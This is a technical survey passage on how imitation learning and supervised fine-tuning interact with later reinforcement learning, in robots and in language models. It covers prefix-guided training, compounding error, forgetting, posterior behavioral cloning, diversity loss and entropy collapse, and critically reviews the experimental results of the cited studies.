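The experiments support the idea most strongly when demonstrations are scarce. In a simulated task where a robot arm must lift any object from a table, cloning 20 demonstrations gave a success rate of 19%. Reinforcement learning with the same 20 demonstrations in its training data never succeeded. With the clone as a guide, the same algorithm reached 91%. With 20,000 demonstrations, cloning reached 92%, reinforcement learning without the guide 93%, and reinforcement learning with the guide 95%, so a guide could add little.

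Uchendu and colleagues also tried handing over at a random moment in each attempt. On the grasping tasks this worked about as well as the ordered schedule, and they infer that good states may matter more than their order. Their maze results fit that inference less well. In a medium-sized maze with 100,000 recorded steps of earlier data, the ordered schedule scored 87 and random handovers scored 56. Order probably matters more as the route to the reward gets longer, as it does in the 20-step arithmetic.

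A guide can also waste the learner's time. For example, one that stands still at the entrance of a maze keeps the learner there until the schedule runs out. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that changing the schedule can also disrupt a policy that has already learned to cope with the old handover point.

### Giving a language model part of the solution

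For a language model working on a mathematics problem, the state is the text so far, so anyone can restart the model halfway through a solution by pasting in the first half, without a special simulator. Several groups took up the idea in 2025 and 2026. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) traces it to Salimans and Chen's Atari work, and reports that models trained this way solved problems that neither SFT nor ordinary reinforcement learning could.

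The most informative comparison comes from Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, because it uses the same solutions in two ways. They collected problems so hard that the original model would usually fail all of 512 attempts, and sampled until they had one correct solution to each. One model learned to imitate those solutions before reinforcement learning. A second model was given only the opening part of a solution, its *prefix*, and learned from reward how to finish. It also practised on the original problems, and no update raised the probability of the prefix itself. The prefix-trained model reached the same training reward with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions, and finished with more than three times the accuracy on the original training problems.

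In this comparison, demonstrations helped more by giving the learner better states to practise from than by giving it better actions to imitate, at least when each problem had a single worked solution. The comparison somewhat disadvantages imitation, since SFT on so few examples encourages memorization. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that stopping SFT early or using far more solutions could reduce its problems.

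They also proved that if the prefixes come from correct solutions, and the network can represent a policy that reproduces those solutions, then any policy that does best on the mixture of prefixed and original problems also does best on the original problems alone. Learning with prefixes can be exponentially faster than learning without them because, as in the 20-step task, the learner masters the end of a solution from long prefixes before it faces shorter ones.

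The theory doesn't explain why practice from the middle improves the opening steps. When Setlur and colleagues trained only on prefixed problems, accuracy on the original problems rose substantially. A policy stored as a separate table entry for each state could not improve this way, because training would never update the entries for the opening steps. A neural network shares parameters between states, so what it learns about finishing can change how it starts. The trained model could also abandon a poor strategy in the prefix and find a better one.

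Methods differ in how much of the solution they reveal. Setlur and colleagues found that on some problems accuracy stays near zero until the prefix includes a key idea, such as a crucial lemma, and then jumps. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes accuracy rising more steadily with prefix length, and aims for the length at which about half the attempts succeed. This suits pass-or-fail rewards, whose variance, p(1 − p) for a success rate p, is greatest when p is one half. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a simpler rule that reveals one more segment after a round with no correct answers and hides one after a round with at least one. With eight attempts per round, this rule keeps the success rate around 8%, where about half the rounds produce no correct answer. The model therefore practises on much harder versions of the problem and wastes more rounds than it would with a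 one-half target, but it depends less on the help.

The main worry is that the model will come to depend on partial solutions, which it won't be given when it is in use. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a hint is useful only if the success it produces would still be plausible without it. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) uses prefixes to generate solutions but computes the update as if the model had seen only the original problem, with a correction for the difference. If the model writes a crucial step with probability 0.5 when it sees the prefix and 0.001 when it doesn't, a full correction multiplies that step's contribution by 0.002. So the correction shrinks the contribution most for the steps the model most needs help to find. *POPE* (2026) instead keeps the prefix in the prompt, takes it from a human or other trusted solution, and instructs the model to build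 on it.

### Small errors that lead off the path

A clone can lead a learner to good states only if it stays near them. In the 20-step task, the 95% clone leaves the demonstrated path in 64% of its attempts, but a wrong choice ends the attempt, which limits the damage. A robot that drifts slightly off course keeps going, so it encounters a view that no demonstration contained, makes a larger error, and drifts further. If the deviation grows by 5% at every step, one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

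This is called *compounding error*. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) defines the severe form as one where the ratio of the clone's error on its own path to its error on the demonstrator's path grows exponentially with the number of steps. Earlier theory shows that this can happen in continuous control even when the demonstrator recovers well from disturbances. With discrete choices, such as words or chess moves, the growth is polynomial at worst and sometimes absent. The danger is therefore greater for robot arms than for language models, although a language model's long solution can still go wrong early.

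More flawless demonstrations don't necessarily help, because a demonstrator who never drifts off the path never shows how to recover. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding small random disturbances while the demonstrator acts can prevent the clone's errors from growing exponentially. The recordings then include states just off the path, along with the right corrections. If the system is stable by itself, the clone can instead commit to several actions at a time without checking its position between them, which keeps it from overreacting to its own errors. Reinforcement learning can also help, since the learner visits states the demonstrations missed and can learn from reward how to get back. But it learns this only if it sometimes recovers by chance, and its skills at later stages may decay while it practises near the start.

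### Skills lost before the learner needs them

If the policy were a table with separate probabilities for each state, skills for states it doesn't yet visit would stay unchanged until the learner reached them. In a neural network, every update for states near the start also changes the parameters that produce behaviour later in the task, and the learner has no data from those later states to correct the changes.

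*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) traced this decay in three environments. In one, a simulated robot had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt and push an object around a wall. The pretrained policy could already do the last two. While it learned to hammer and push, its success on the final stage fell to zero within 100,000 steps, and it did no better overall than a policy trained from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, the team pretrained an agent from the seventh room onwards and then started it in the first room. By the time it reached the seventh room, after about 20 million steps, it had lost much of its ability there and never fully regained it.

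The experimenters had deliberately left those policies unable to handle the start of the task, but imitation alone can produce much the same problem, as it did in the dungeon game NetHack. A clone trained on 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, the strongest program for the game, scored over 5,000 points. But its small errors added up, and it rarely left the first level, whereas AutoAscend routinely did. Further training with ordinary reinforcement learning made the clone worse. When Wołczyk and colleagues added a penalty, similar to the KL penalty, for departing from the clone's choices in the states the learner was visiting, the score rose above 10,000.

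The right remedy depends on the gap. The penalty that worked in NetHack failed completely on the robot sequence because it held the learner to the pretrained policy's useless behaviour at the hammering stage. When the learner instead rehearsed the pretrained policy's choices on stored states from the later stages, the robot completed all four stages 80% of the time. In NetHack, rehearsal also preserved the skill of solving box-pushing puzzles deep in the dungeon, which the penalty preserved poorly. Solving these puzzles unlocks equipment that matters later but earns no immediate points, so reward does little to maintain the skill.

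Methods designed to prevent forgetting restored the benefit of pretraining, which strengthens the case that forgetting caused the poor results. But these methods also preserve bad habits along with good ones. The networks were small by current standards, all below a billion parameters. Forgetting here means losing a particular skill, which differs from losing plasticity, the general ability to learn. Backward training should suffer less from this kind of forgetting, because every successful attempt from an earlier start still passes through the later states, so the learner keeps practising them.

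### Warming up on the policy's own data

Forgetting can begin in the first few thousand steps after the handoff. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, studied learners pretrained on recorded experience that included rewards, which plain cloning doesn't use. Each learner had a policy and a Q-function, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Pretraining had deliberately kept those estimates low for unfamiliar actions. When the learner began to act for itself, it met unfamiliar situations and used the low estimates to compute new ones, so the estimates kept falling. By the time they recovered, the policy had often lost the behaviour it had learned in pretraining.

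Their fix was to freeze the pretrained policy for its first 5,000 steps in the environment and use it only to collect data. They then discarded the original recordings and began learning from the new data. Without this warm-up, performance was lower or much more erratic in the three environments where they compared the two. On a real robot inserting a peg, 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 of learning raised the success rate from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20.

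Zhou and colleagues tested whether any initial data would help by stopping the network from overfitting to its first few experiences. On two simulated kitchen tasks, they filled the initial store with the results of random actions. This helped hardly more than starting with no data, while data from the pretrained policy helped a great deal. The benefit came from experience in the part of the task where the pretrained policy operates. The test doesn't separate the effect of the states from that of the actions, because random play differs in both. The result also doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, which has no Q-function whose estimates could keep falling.

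## How imitation can remove options before reinforcement learning starts

The probabilities of all the actions in a situation add up to one, so behaviour cloning can raise some of them only by lowering others. If the demonstrations leave out a useful action, its probability falls along with those of the useless ones, and the learner may begin reinforcement learning with hardly any chance of trying it. This can happen even when the demonstrations are good, if there are too few of them.

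### A useful action missing from the data

Suppose a demonstrator takes a useful action 10% of the time in some situation, and the dataset contains ten visits to that situation. The probability that the action is missing from all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it is missing, a clone stored as a table of observed frequencies gives it probability zero, so the learner never tries it.

*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that cloning goes wrong because it fits only the one demonstrator that best explains the data, when many others could have produced it. The paper's method instead averages over all possible demonstrators, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. If every demonstrator is equally plausible beforehand, this average is the smoothed estimate from the junction example, which adds one to every action's count. With four actions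 and ten visits, the missing action gets a probability of 1/14, or about 0.07. After 1,000 visits without it, the action would get only 1/1,004, because by then its absence is good evidence that the demonstrator avoids it.

If demonstrations leave out an action, the learner may never discover that it is the best one. Suppose a slot machine has three arms, and the demonstrator pulls the first 96% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. The first arm pays nothing. One of the other two always pays 1 and the other never pays, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The probability that five demonstrations all show the first arm is 0.96⁵, or about 0.82. Pulling each of the other arms once would reveal which one pays, but a learner that clones these five demonstrations only ever pulls the first, so its experience is the same in both cases. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that even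 after unlimited practice, such a learner can only guess which arm pays, and in the worse of the two cases it falls short of the best policy by at least one half.

The theory of coverage partly addresses this problem. Chen and colleagues measure coverage as an average over the answers in the data, so a missing answer reduces it by no more than that answer's share of the data. A dataset of n examples is unlikely to miss anything much more common than 1/n, so the loss is usually small. In the slot-machine example, the clone lacks only 4% of the demonstrator's behaviour, but that 4% includes every action that gives a reward. The clone's average reward per pull is only 0.02 below the demonstrator's, but 1 below the best policy's. Missing actions therefore matter most when the best behaviour was rare among the demonstrators, and hardly at all when their usual behaviour was already best.

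### Why plain noise is an expensive repair

An engineer could make the clone act at random now and then, so that it eventually tries everything. But a clone that has learned every step of the 20-step task perfectly and acts at random 10% of the time finishes 36% of its attempts, no better than the 95% clone. To finish 98%, it can act at random on only about 0.2% of steps. At that rate, an action that the clone has missed in some other situation gets a probability of 0.001.

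Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. Suppose the clone learns from T demonstrations of a task with H steps, S situations and A actions. A noisy clone that keeps the performance guarantee of an ordinary one may need on the order of A·T / (H²·S·log T) times as many samples as the demonstrator to produce a missing action. This factor grows with the number of demonstrations because more data makes the clone better and leaves less room for noise. More data also doesn't fill every gap. The proof uses a situation so rare that the dataset has a fair chance of containing it exactly once. The demonstrator takes each of two actions there half the time, but if the situation appears only once, the clone learns only the action it saw.

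The posterior rule adds randomness mainly where the data are thin. In a situation that appears once in the demonstrations, the clone may well be wrong, so randomizing its choices does little harm. In a situation that appears a thousand times, the rule almost reproduces the clone. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that mixing a small share of the posterior rule into the clone preserves the clone's guarantee up to a constant factor. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the mixed policy needs about A + H times as many samples as the demonstrator to produce the demonstrator's rarer actions, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. With four actions and 20 steps, that is a factor of 24, and it barely changes as the dataset grows. No policy with the same guarantee can do much better than a factor of A. These theorems apply to tabular problems and concern only whether the learner can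 sample an action. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that covering the demonstrator's actions doesn't guarantee efficient reinforcement learning afterwards.

### Robots trained on a few demonstrations

Robot arms have continuous actions, so there is no table of action probabilities to smooth. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead trained several networks on random resamples of the demonstrations and measured how much the networks' predictions differed in each situation. They added noise to the demonstrated actions, scaled to those differences, and trained the final policy on the noisy actions. For comparison, they trained one policy on the original demonstrations and another with the same amount of noise in every situation.

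On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the three policies performed about equally well at first. The ordinary clone succeeded 22.2% of the time, the clone with plain noise 20.9%, and the posterior policy 23.5%. Each policy then made 1,000 attempts at a task, from which a second network learned to estimate which actions lead to success. The robot then sampled several actions from its policy at each step and took the one with the highest estimate. Success rose to 33.1% for the ordinary clone, 43.1% for the clone with plain noise, and 55.1% for the posterior policy.

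Plain noise thus achieved nearly half of the posterior policy's advantage, even though it does poorly in the theory. On a simulated task that involves moving a can, plain noise scored 77.9% after 1,000 attempts, compared with 75.0% for the posterior policy and 70.3% for the ordinary clone. After 2,000 attempts, the posterior policy was ahead, at 84.5% against 82.4%. The standard errors are between one and three points, so the results on that task don't clearly favor either plain noise or the posterior policy.

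On a real robot arm, the team trained policies on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the ordinary clone had improved from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5, and the posterior policy from 7 to 13. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the posterior policy also did better on a second task, picking up a banana, where it succeeded 16 times and the clone 10.

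On a simulated lifting task, the posterior policy helped by giving the robot better actions to choose from, not by collecting better data. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested this by using one policy to make the practice attempts and another to supply the actions from which the robot later chose. Success was 68.1% when the ordinary clone did both. It rose to 82.7% when the clone made the attempts and the posterior policy supplied the actions, about the same as when the posterior policy did both. With the roles reversed, success fell to 29.4%. The clone's data were therefore good enough to identify the better actions once they were available. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO don't allow this separation, because they train the same policy that makes the practice attempts. The posterior policy also helped with a policy-gradient method, reaching 75% success in placing a square nut with about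 half as many samples as the clone.

The advantage also depended on having few demonstrations. On the square-nut task, with a different reinforcement learning method, it had disappeared by the time the dataset contained 50. This fits the theory that the problem comes from gaps in the data. But the researchers deliberately kept their datasets small to leave room for improvement, so the result is a weak guide to systems trained on hundreds of thousands of examples.

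### Rare actions cost time

A network that ends in a softmax never gives an action exactly zero probability, so it can't get completely stuck in the slot-machine trap. But imitation can make a good action so unlikely that the network needs more training to learn it, and the two-action example shows how the amount of extra training grows.

Suppose the two actions start at one half each, and the demonstrations show only the worse one. Let q be the probability of the better action. Cloning widens the gap between the two scores at the rate 2q. When the gap is large, q is close to exp(−gap), so after t units of cloning

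q ≈ 1/(2t).

The probability of the better action falls to 0.01 after about 50 units of cloning and to 0.0001 after about 5,000. In general, after t units it is about q = 1/(2t). Reinforcement learning then takes about 1/(2·d·q) units to bring it back to one half, where d is the action's advantage in average reward over the other action. Substituting for q gives t/d, so with d = 0.1, undoing the cloning takes ten times as long as the cloning did, even with exact gradients.

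On this account, the damage depends on what the demonstrations contain and how long the learner copies them. Shared parameters could make a real network do better or worse than the formula predicts.

### Rising accuracy, shrinking coverage

In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) found that longer imitation training can make robot policies more accurate while reducing their coverage, the chance of at least one success in many attempts. They trained policies on 200 demonstrations per task and tested them throughout training, making many attempts from each starting position. Coverage peaked early and then fell, while the success rate of single attempts kept rising. The policies were becoming more reliable from positions they already handled well but losing their occasional successes from the hard ones.

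Further training can raise a policy's pass@1 while lowering its pass@10, as an invented example with two starting positions shows. If a policy succeeds with probability 0.5 from one position and 0.1 from the other, its average pass@1 is 0.30 and its average pass@10 is 0.83. If further training changes those probabilities to 0.7 and 0.01, pass@1 rises to 0.36 but pass@10 falls to 0.55.

Sun and colleagues attribute the loss of coverage to overfitting. They trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations and compared their predictions in situations that neither had seen. The predictions became more similar at first, then less similar as each policy fitted the peculiarities of its own set. The loss of coverage also affected later reinforcement learning. Of two checkpoints from the same run with similar pass@1, the earlier one had higher pass@k at large k and improved more under reinforcement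 learning. But much earlier checkpoints, which had lower pass@1, did better on some tasks only after a long period of reinforcement learning, so high coverage didn't always make up for low accuracy.

In the same study's independent test, posterior cloning preserved pass@10 better than ordinary cloning but lowered pass@1 on some tasks, whereas Wagenmaker and colleagues found no loss in initial performance. Sun and colleagues suspect that the altered actions sometimes no longer fit the camera image recorded with them.

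### What SFT does to a language model's variety

Several studies have found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a language model's answers less varied. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a consistent reduction, but leaves open how preserving variety would affect later reinforcement learning. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), entropy dropped noticeably after each pass through the data, even with a KL penalty. Limiting how much each update could change the model, much as GRPO does, prevented the collapse.

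How much variety SFT removes depends on the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces one model through several stages of training. SFT on reasoning answers from two teacher models removed 62% of the pretrained model's diversity. A further round of SFT on data from more sources reduced the loss to 38%. The losses were greatest on easy tasks with one dominant solution method, where repetition is reasonable.

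A fall in entropy therefore doesn't always mean that the model has lost anything useful. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares light, moderate and heavy SFT on a mathematics test. Entropy at the handoff to RL was 0.281, 0.184 and 0.024, respectively. Accuracy was 9.7%, 15.2% and 15.8%, and pass@k, for the larger k in the study, was 23.4%, 30.5% and 27.0%. Between light and moderate SFT, entropy fell by about a third, yet the model could solve more problems within k tries. Between moderate and heavy SFT, entropy fell by almost 90% and accuracy rose by 0.6 points, but the model could solve fewer problems within k tries.

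Board games make it easier to tell useful variety from useless variety, because a program can work out every optimal move. If a position has four equally good moves, a perfect player's entropy can be anywhere from zero to 2 bits, and demonstrations that always show the same move push the entropy towards zero without improving play. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that language models often lost more entropy during SFT than their gain in accuracy required. Training on several optimal moves per position partly prevented this loss. The games were small and deterministic, and the experiments mainly used one family of models.

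It is harder to show that the missing variety would have helped reinforcement learning. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) rewarded entropy during SFT only at tokens where several continuations were reasonable. After the same reinforcement learning, average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks were 2.06 points higher than with ordinary SFT for one model and 1.20 points higher for another. These modest gains suggest that ordinary SFT had removed little that these models needed.

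### More SFT and worse reinforcement learning

Aphale and Liu (2026) found a much larger effect in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They trained two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 5,000 programming problems with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They saved Qwen at five points between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data, and DeepSeek at four of those points. Each saved model then went through 400 steps of the same reinforcement learning, a variant of GRPO with groups of eight, no KL penalty, and a reward only for programs that passed all their tests. They repeated everything with three random seeds and tested the models on 40 separate problems.

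The table below gives the results for Qwen, averaged over the seeds. The third column is the highest pass@10 during reinforcement learning, measured with 20 samples per problem. The last two columns come from an evaluation with 128 samples per problem.

| Passes of SFT | pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | pass@10 before RL | pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
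| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.553 |

More SFT generally raised accuracy before reinforcement learning but lowered the peak accuracy reached during it. Choosing the most accurate model before reinforcement learning would have meant choosing the one with the lowest peak. DeepSeek did not show this reversal. Its peaks were all between 0.861 and 0.891, and every version improved slightly in the 128-sample evaluation.

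The reversal on Qwen looks much smaller in the 128-sample evaluation. The gap between the lightest and heaviest SFT is 0.325 at the peak but only 0.044 after training, which is less than two of the 40 problems. Choosing the highest of several tests inflates a peak a little, but that can't explain most of the difference, because the gap was also wide at the end of training. In the run that Aphale and Liu describe in most detail, the lightly trained model's final pass@10 was 2.37 times that of the heavily trained one, while the ratio of the averages in the 128-sample evaluation is 1.08. Drawing more samples should make an estimate more precise without shifting it, and Aphale and Liu do not reconcile the two sets of numbers.

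By both measures, the model with the highest pass@10 before reinforcement learning had the lowest after it. But by the more thorough measure, reinforcement learning made all five versions of Qwen worse, and the best result came from 1.9 passes of SFT. So the experiment only compares how much reinforcement learning harmed each version.

### From alike to wrong

Aphale and Liu explain the failure on Qwen as a cycle with five steps:

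1. Long SFT lowers the policy's entropy.
2. The policy writes nearly identical answers to each prompt, and its accuracy collapses towards zero.
3. The rewards within each group of eight become nearly uniform.
4. With no differences in reward, the gradient all but vanishes.
5. The policy stagnates, and leftover momentum in the optimizer, together with a routine shrinking of the weights, erodes its ability further.

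Uniform rewards do make the gradient vanish, which is why half of all groups of eight are useless at a success rate of 0.083. But it doesn't follow that answers that are alike are wrong. A policy that always gave the same answer to a problem would be right every time on some problems and wrong every time on others. Rewards within each group would be uniform, so GRPO would not update the policy and its accuracy should stay the same. Yet the accuracy of the most heavily trained Qwen fell from 0.187 before reinforcement learning to 0.085 at step 50 and 0.020 at step 200.

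Much of that fall came too early for the cycle to explain, because the learner still had plenty of signal. At success rates between 0.187 and 0.085, roughly 50% to 80% of groups contain both right and wrong answers, assuming the training problems were about as hard as the test problems.

The answers also still varied when accuracy was at its lowest. At step 200, pass@1 was 0.020 and pass@10 was 0.176. With one fixed answer per problem, the two figures would have been equal. If every problem had the same 2% chance of success, pass@10 would have been 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 0.183, the highest possible value at that average. Successes had therefore become rare, but they were spread across problems and attempts about as widely as possible. By step 400, pass@10 had partly recovered to 0.331, so the gradient had not fallen to zero either.

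The evidence that SFT removed options before reinforcement learning is also thin. At that point, the most heavily trained Qwen had a higher pass@10 than the most lightly trained one. Its pass@64 was lower, at 0.897 against 0.932, but that is a difference of between one and two problems out of 40. Entropy fell from 0.227 to 0.120 in natural-log units, but Aphale and Liu measured it only for the first token of the answer, and a model can begin every answer with the same token and still write very different programs.

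Across the 15 Qwen runs, higher entropy at the handoff was associated with a higher peak, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Accuracy at the handoff predicted the peak at least as well, but in the opposite direction, with a correlation of −0.75. Both measures change with the amount of SFT, as would any other effect of long SFT on the network. The entropy values also don't carry over from one model to the other. After 5.8 passes, DeepSeek had an entropy of 0.185, lower than Qwen's after a single pass, and it still improved. Aphale and Liu attribute this to DeepSeek's accuracy, which was always at least four times the level at which half the groups become useless. But Qwen also started at about twice that level, so the threshold doesn't explain why Qwen's accuracy then fell.

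### Two attempts at a rescue

Aphale and Liu tried two remedies on Qwen, each with one seed. The first, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, lowered the peak pass@10 from 0.824 to 0.684 after one pass of SFT, and from 0.527 to 0.461 after 5.8 passes. Penalizing the model for moving away from where SFT left it can slow further narrowing, but it can't restore the options SFT has already removed, and it also hinders the changes that would restore them. They tried only one coefficient, so a different strength might have worked.

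The other remedy was label smoothing, which trains the model to give a little probability to every token in its vocabulary as well as the demonstrated one. After 5.8 passes of smoothed SFT, accuracy before reinforcement learning was 0.600, more than three times the figure without smoothing, but pass@10 peaked at only 0.214 during reinforcement learning, the lowest peak in the study. Aphale and Liu argue that smoothing spreads probability over the whole vocabulary instead of over plausible alternatives, so it raises entropy without adding useful options. That is a good reason not to treat entropy as a goal in itself, but it doesn't fit the result. Their argument implies that smoothing should have made correct answers rarer, yet accuracy before reinforcement learning was higher with smoothing.

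At an accuracy of 0.600, fewer than 2% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong if the problems were equally hard. The smoothed model therefore began with plenty of correct answers and training signal, yet by the first test at step 50 its pass@10 was far below its starting single-attempt accuracy. A shortage of options at the start of reinforcement learning can't explain that drop. Long SFT may instead have changed the network's parameters in a way that made further training destructive, or the reinforcement learning may have been unstable.

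## Whether falling entropy during reinforcement learning sets a ceiling

Entropy also collapses in models that have had no SFT. A pretrained language model often gives varied answers at the start of reinforcement learning, but within a few hundred updates its output becomes almost deterministic, and it hardly improves after that. Researchers disagree about whether the lost entropy causes the plateau, and about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve anything it couldn't solve before.

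### A law fitted to eleven models

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for a ceiling in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 pretrained models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Their standard runs had no KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. The last 1,600 updates added less than 7% of the improvement.

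They then plotted each model's accuracy on test problems, R, against its entropy, H. The points lay close to the curve

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and its training data. Accuracy rises along this curve as entropy falls. Entropy can't fall below zero, where exp(H) is 1, so accuracy can't rise above b − a.

With the invented values a = 0.2 and b = 0.65, accuracy at an entropy of 0.6 (in natural-log units) is 0.65 − 0.2 × e^0.6, or 29%. It is 38% at an entropy of 0.3, 44% at 0.05, and 45% at zero. A run whose entropy has fallen to 0.05 can therefore gain only one more percentage point, however long it continues.

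For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9% in mathematics and 1.2% in coding. Different reinforcement learning algorithms produced the same curve, and a and b changed smoothly with model size.

A good fit doesn't show that lost entropy causes the plateau, though. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and slowly later, so plotting one against the other will give a smooth curve whatever connects them. The exponential shape isn't strong evidence either, because in the invented example a straight line between the two ends of the curve would miss the middle by only 1.2 points. Low entropy does harm only when a policy puts nearly all its probability on wrong answers, because it then rarely samples anything that could correct them.

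### Why likely successes reduce entropy

The fall in entropy follows from how a softmax policy learns. Suppose an update changes the score of action a by δ(a), and let δ̄ be the average change, weighted by the actions' probabilities. The probability p(a) then changes by about p(a)·(δ(a) − δ̄). Substituting this into the formula for entropy, −Σ p log p, gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ p(a)·(δ(a) − δ̄)·log p(a) = −Cov(log p, δ).

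The covariance is positive if the scores that rise mostly belong to actions that were already likely. In that case entropy falls. The average policy-gradient update changes a score by the learning rate η times the action's probability times its advantage A(a), so

ΔH ≈ −η·Cov(log p(a), p(a)·A(a)).

For example, let three actions have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80. If only the most likely action earns a reward of 1, an update with η = 0.1 concentrates the policy further and lowers entropy by about 0.010. If only the least likely action earns the reward, the same update spreads the policy out and raises entropy by about 0.003.

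Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B. It stayed positive throughout and rose and fell with the rate of entropy loss. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's likely answers were more often right. A very small share of tokens accounted for much of it. At the first step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

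### What imitation has to do with it

Cui and colleagues' 11 models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so SFT can't have caused their loss of entropy. A similar loss in a model that has had SFT counts against SFT only if a matching run without SFT keeps more entropy. SFT may well have lowered entropy before reinforcement learning began, but that is a separate loss. SFT also may not simply move a model further along the same curve, because the curve's coefficients, a and b, depend on the model.

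Pretraining is itself imitation, so it could be the cause instead. Cui and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives language models useful knowledge but also narrows their output. Nobody can test this by starting reinforcement learning from random weights, because such a network would never solve a mathematics problem and so would never receive a reward.

The covariance formula, however, applies to any softmax policy, whether or not it began with imitation. A policy that starts with equal probabilities has a covariance of zero. Once training has made the better actions more likely, the covariance turns positive and entropy falls. Imitation affects when this happens by setting the starting probabilities. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that, in an idealized model of reinforcement learning, entropy rises before it falls exactly when the better strategies start out underweighted.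 In the two-action example, if the better action starts with a probability of 0.01, entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.69 as that probability reaches one half, then falls to zero. The immediate fall that Cui and colleagues saw suggests pretraining had already made the better answers fairly likely on most of their problems.

### Attempts to keep entropy up

If the ceiling were a fixed property of the model, changing the training method wouldn't raise it. Cui and colleagues first tried the standard ways to keep entropy from falling. An entropy bonus had little effect when small and made entropy explode when large. An intermediate bonus kept entropy stable but didn't improve accuracy. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilized entropy, but it reduced accuracy.

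They then targeted the few tokens with very high covariance, using a method called KL-Cov. It ranks the tokens in each batch by covariance and penalizes changes to the top 0.2% for a 7B model, or 0.02% for a 32B model. The penalty is based on distance from the policy that sampled the batch, so it slows the change without tying the learner to its starting point. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-32B scored 36.8% with KL-Cov, compared with 21.8% with ordinary GRPO. Its average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.8% to 52.2%, while the 7B model's average rose by only two points.

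The ceiling therefore depends on how the model is trained. But KL-Cov adds less than its jump on AIME 2024 suggests, because ordinary GRPO was a weak baseline. It had left the 32B model hardly better on that test than the 7B model, which scored 21.2%. A much simpler change, raising GRPO's upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, reached 35.6%. KL-Cov's advantage over that change is mainly in the average, where the simpler method scored 47.2%.

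Part of the entropy collapse comes from a routine setting in the algorithm, the upper clipping limit, which mostly restrains rare tokens. A 20% limit lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012 before the policy draws fresh samples, but it never stops a token that already has probability 0.9. If the rare token hits the limit every time, it needs 22 batches to reach a probability of one half, compared with 16 under a 28% limit. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed the direction of the effect by removing each limit in turn. Entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one, which limits how far training can push a token's probability down.

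Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, report evidence that a model can improve without giving up entropy. They measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training and switched on an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below that level. Entropy dropped sharply, recovered, and then stayed near its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above that of an ordinary run, whose entropy had collapsed. Cui and colleagues had found no benefit from a bonus of fixed size, so adjusting the bonus during training may explain the different result.

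Jin and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy, which would be close to −1 if Cui and colleagues' curve held everywhere. It was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks, and 0.63 on a test of following instructions. Entropy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring accuracy directly. These results don't refute the curve, since it describes runs with no attempt to control entropy, and Cui and colleagues say that it may not be universal.

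Later comparisons support this. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7B model still scored 71.0% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 77.2% for the best method. Clip-Cov, which is related to KL-Cov and leaves some high-covariance tokens out of the update, had the best average score for a 3B model. But on the 7B model, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as the answers grew to the length limit, so a method designed to preserve entropy doesn't guarantee stable training.

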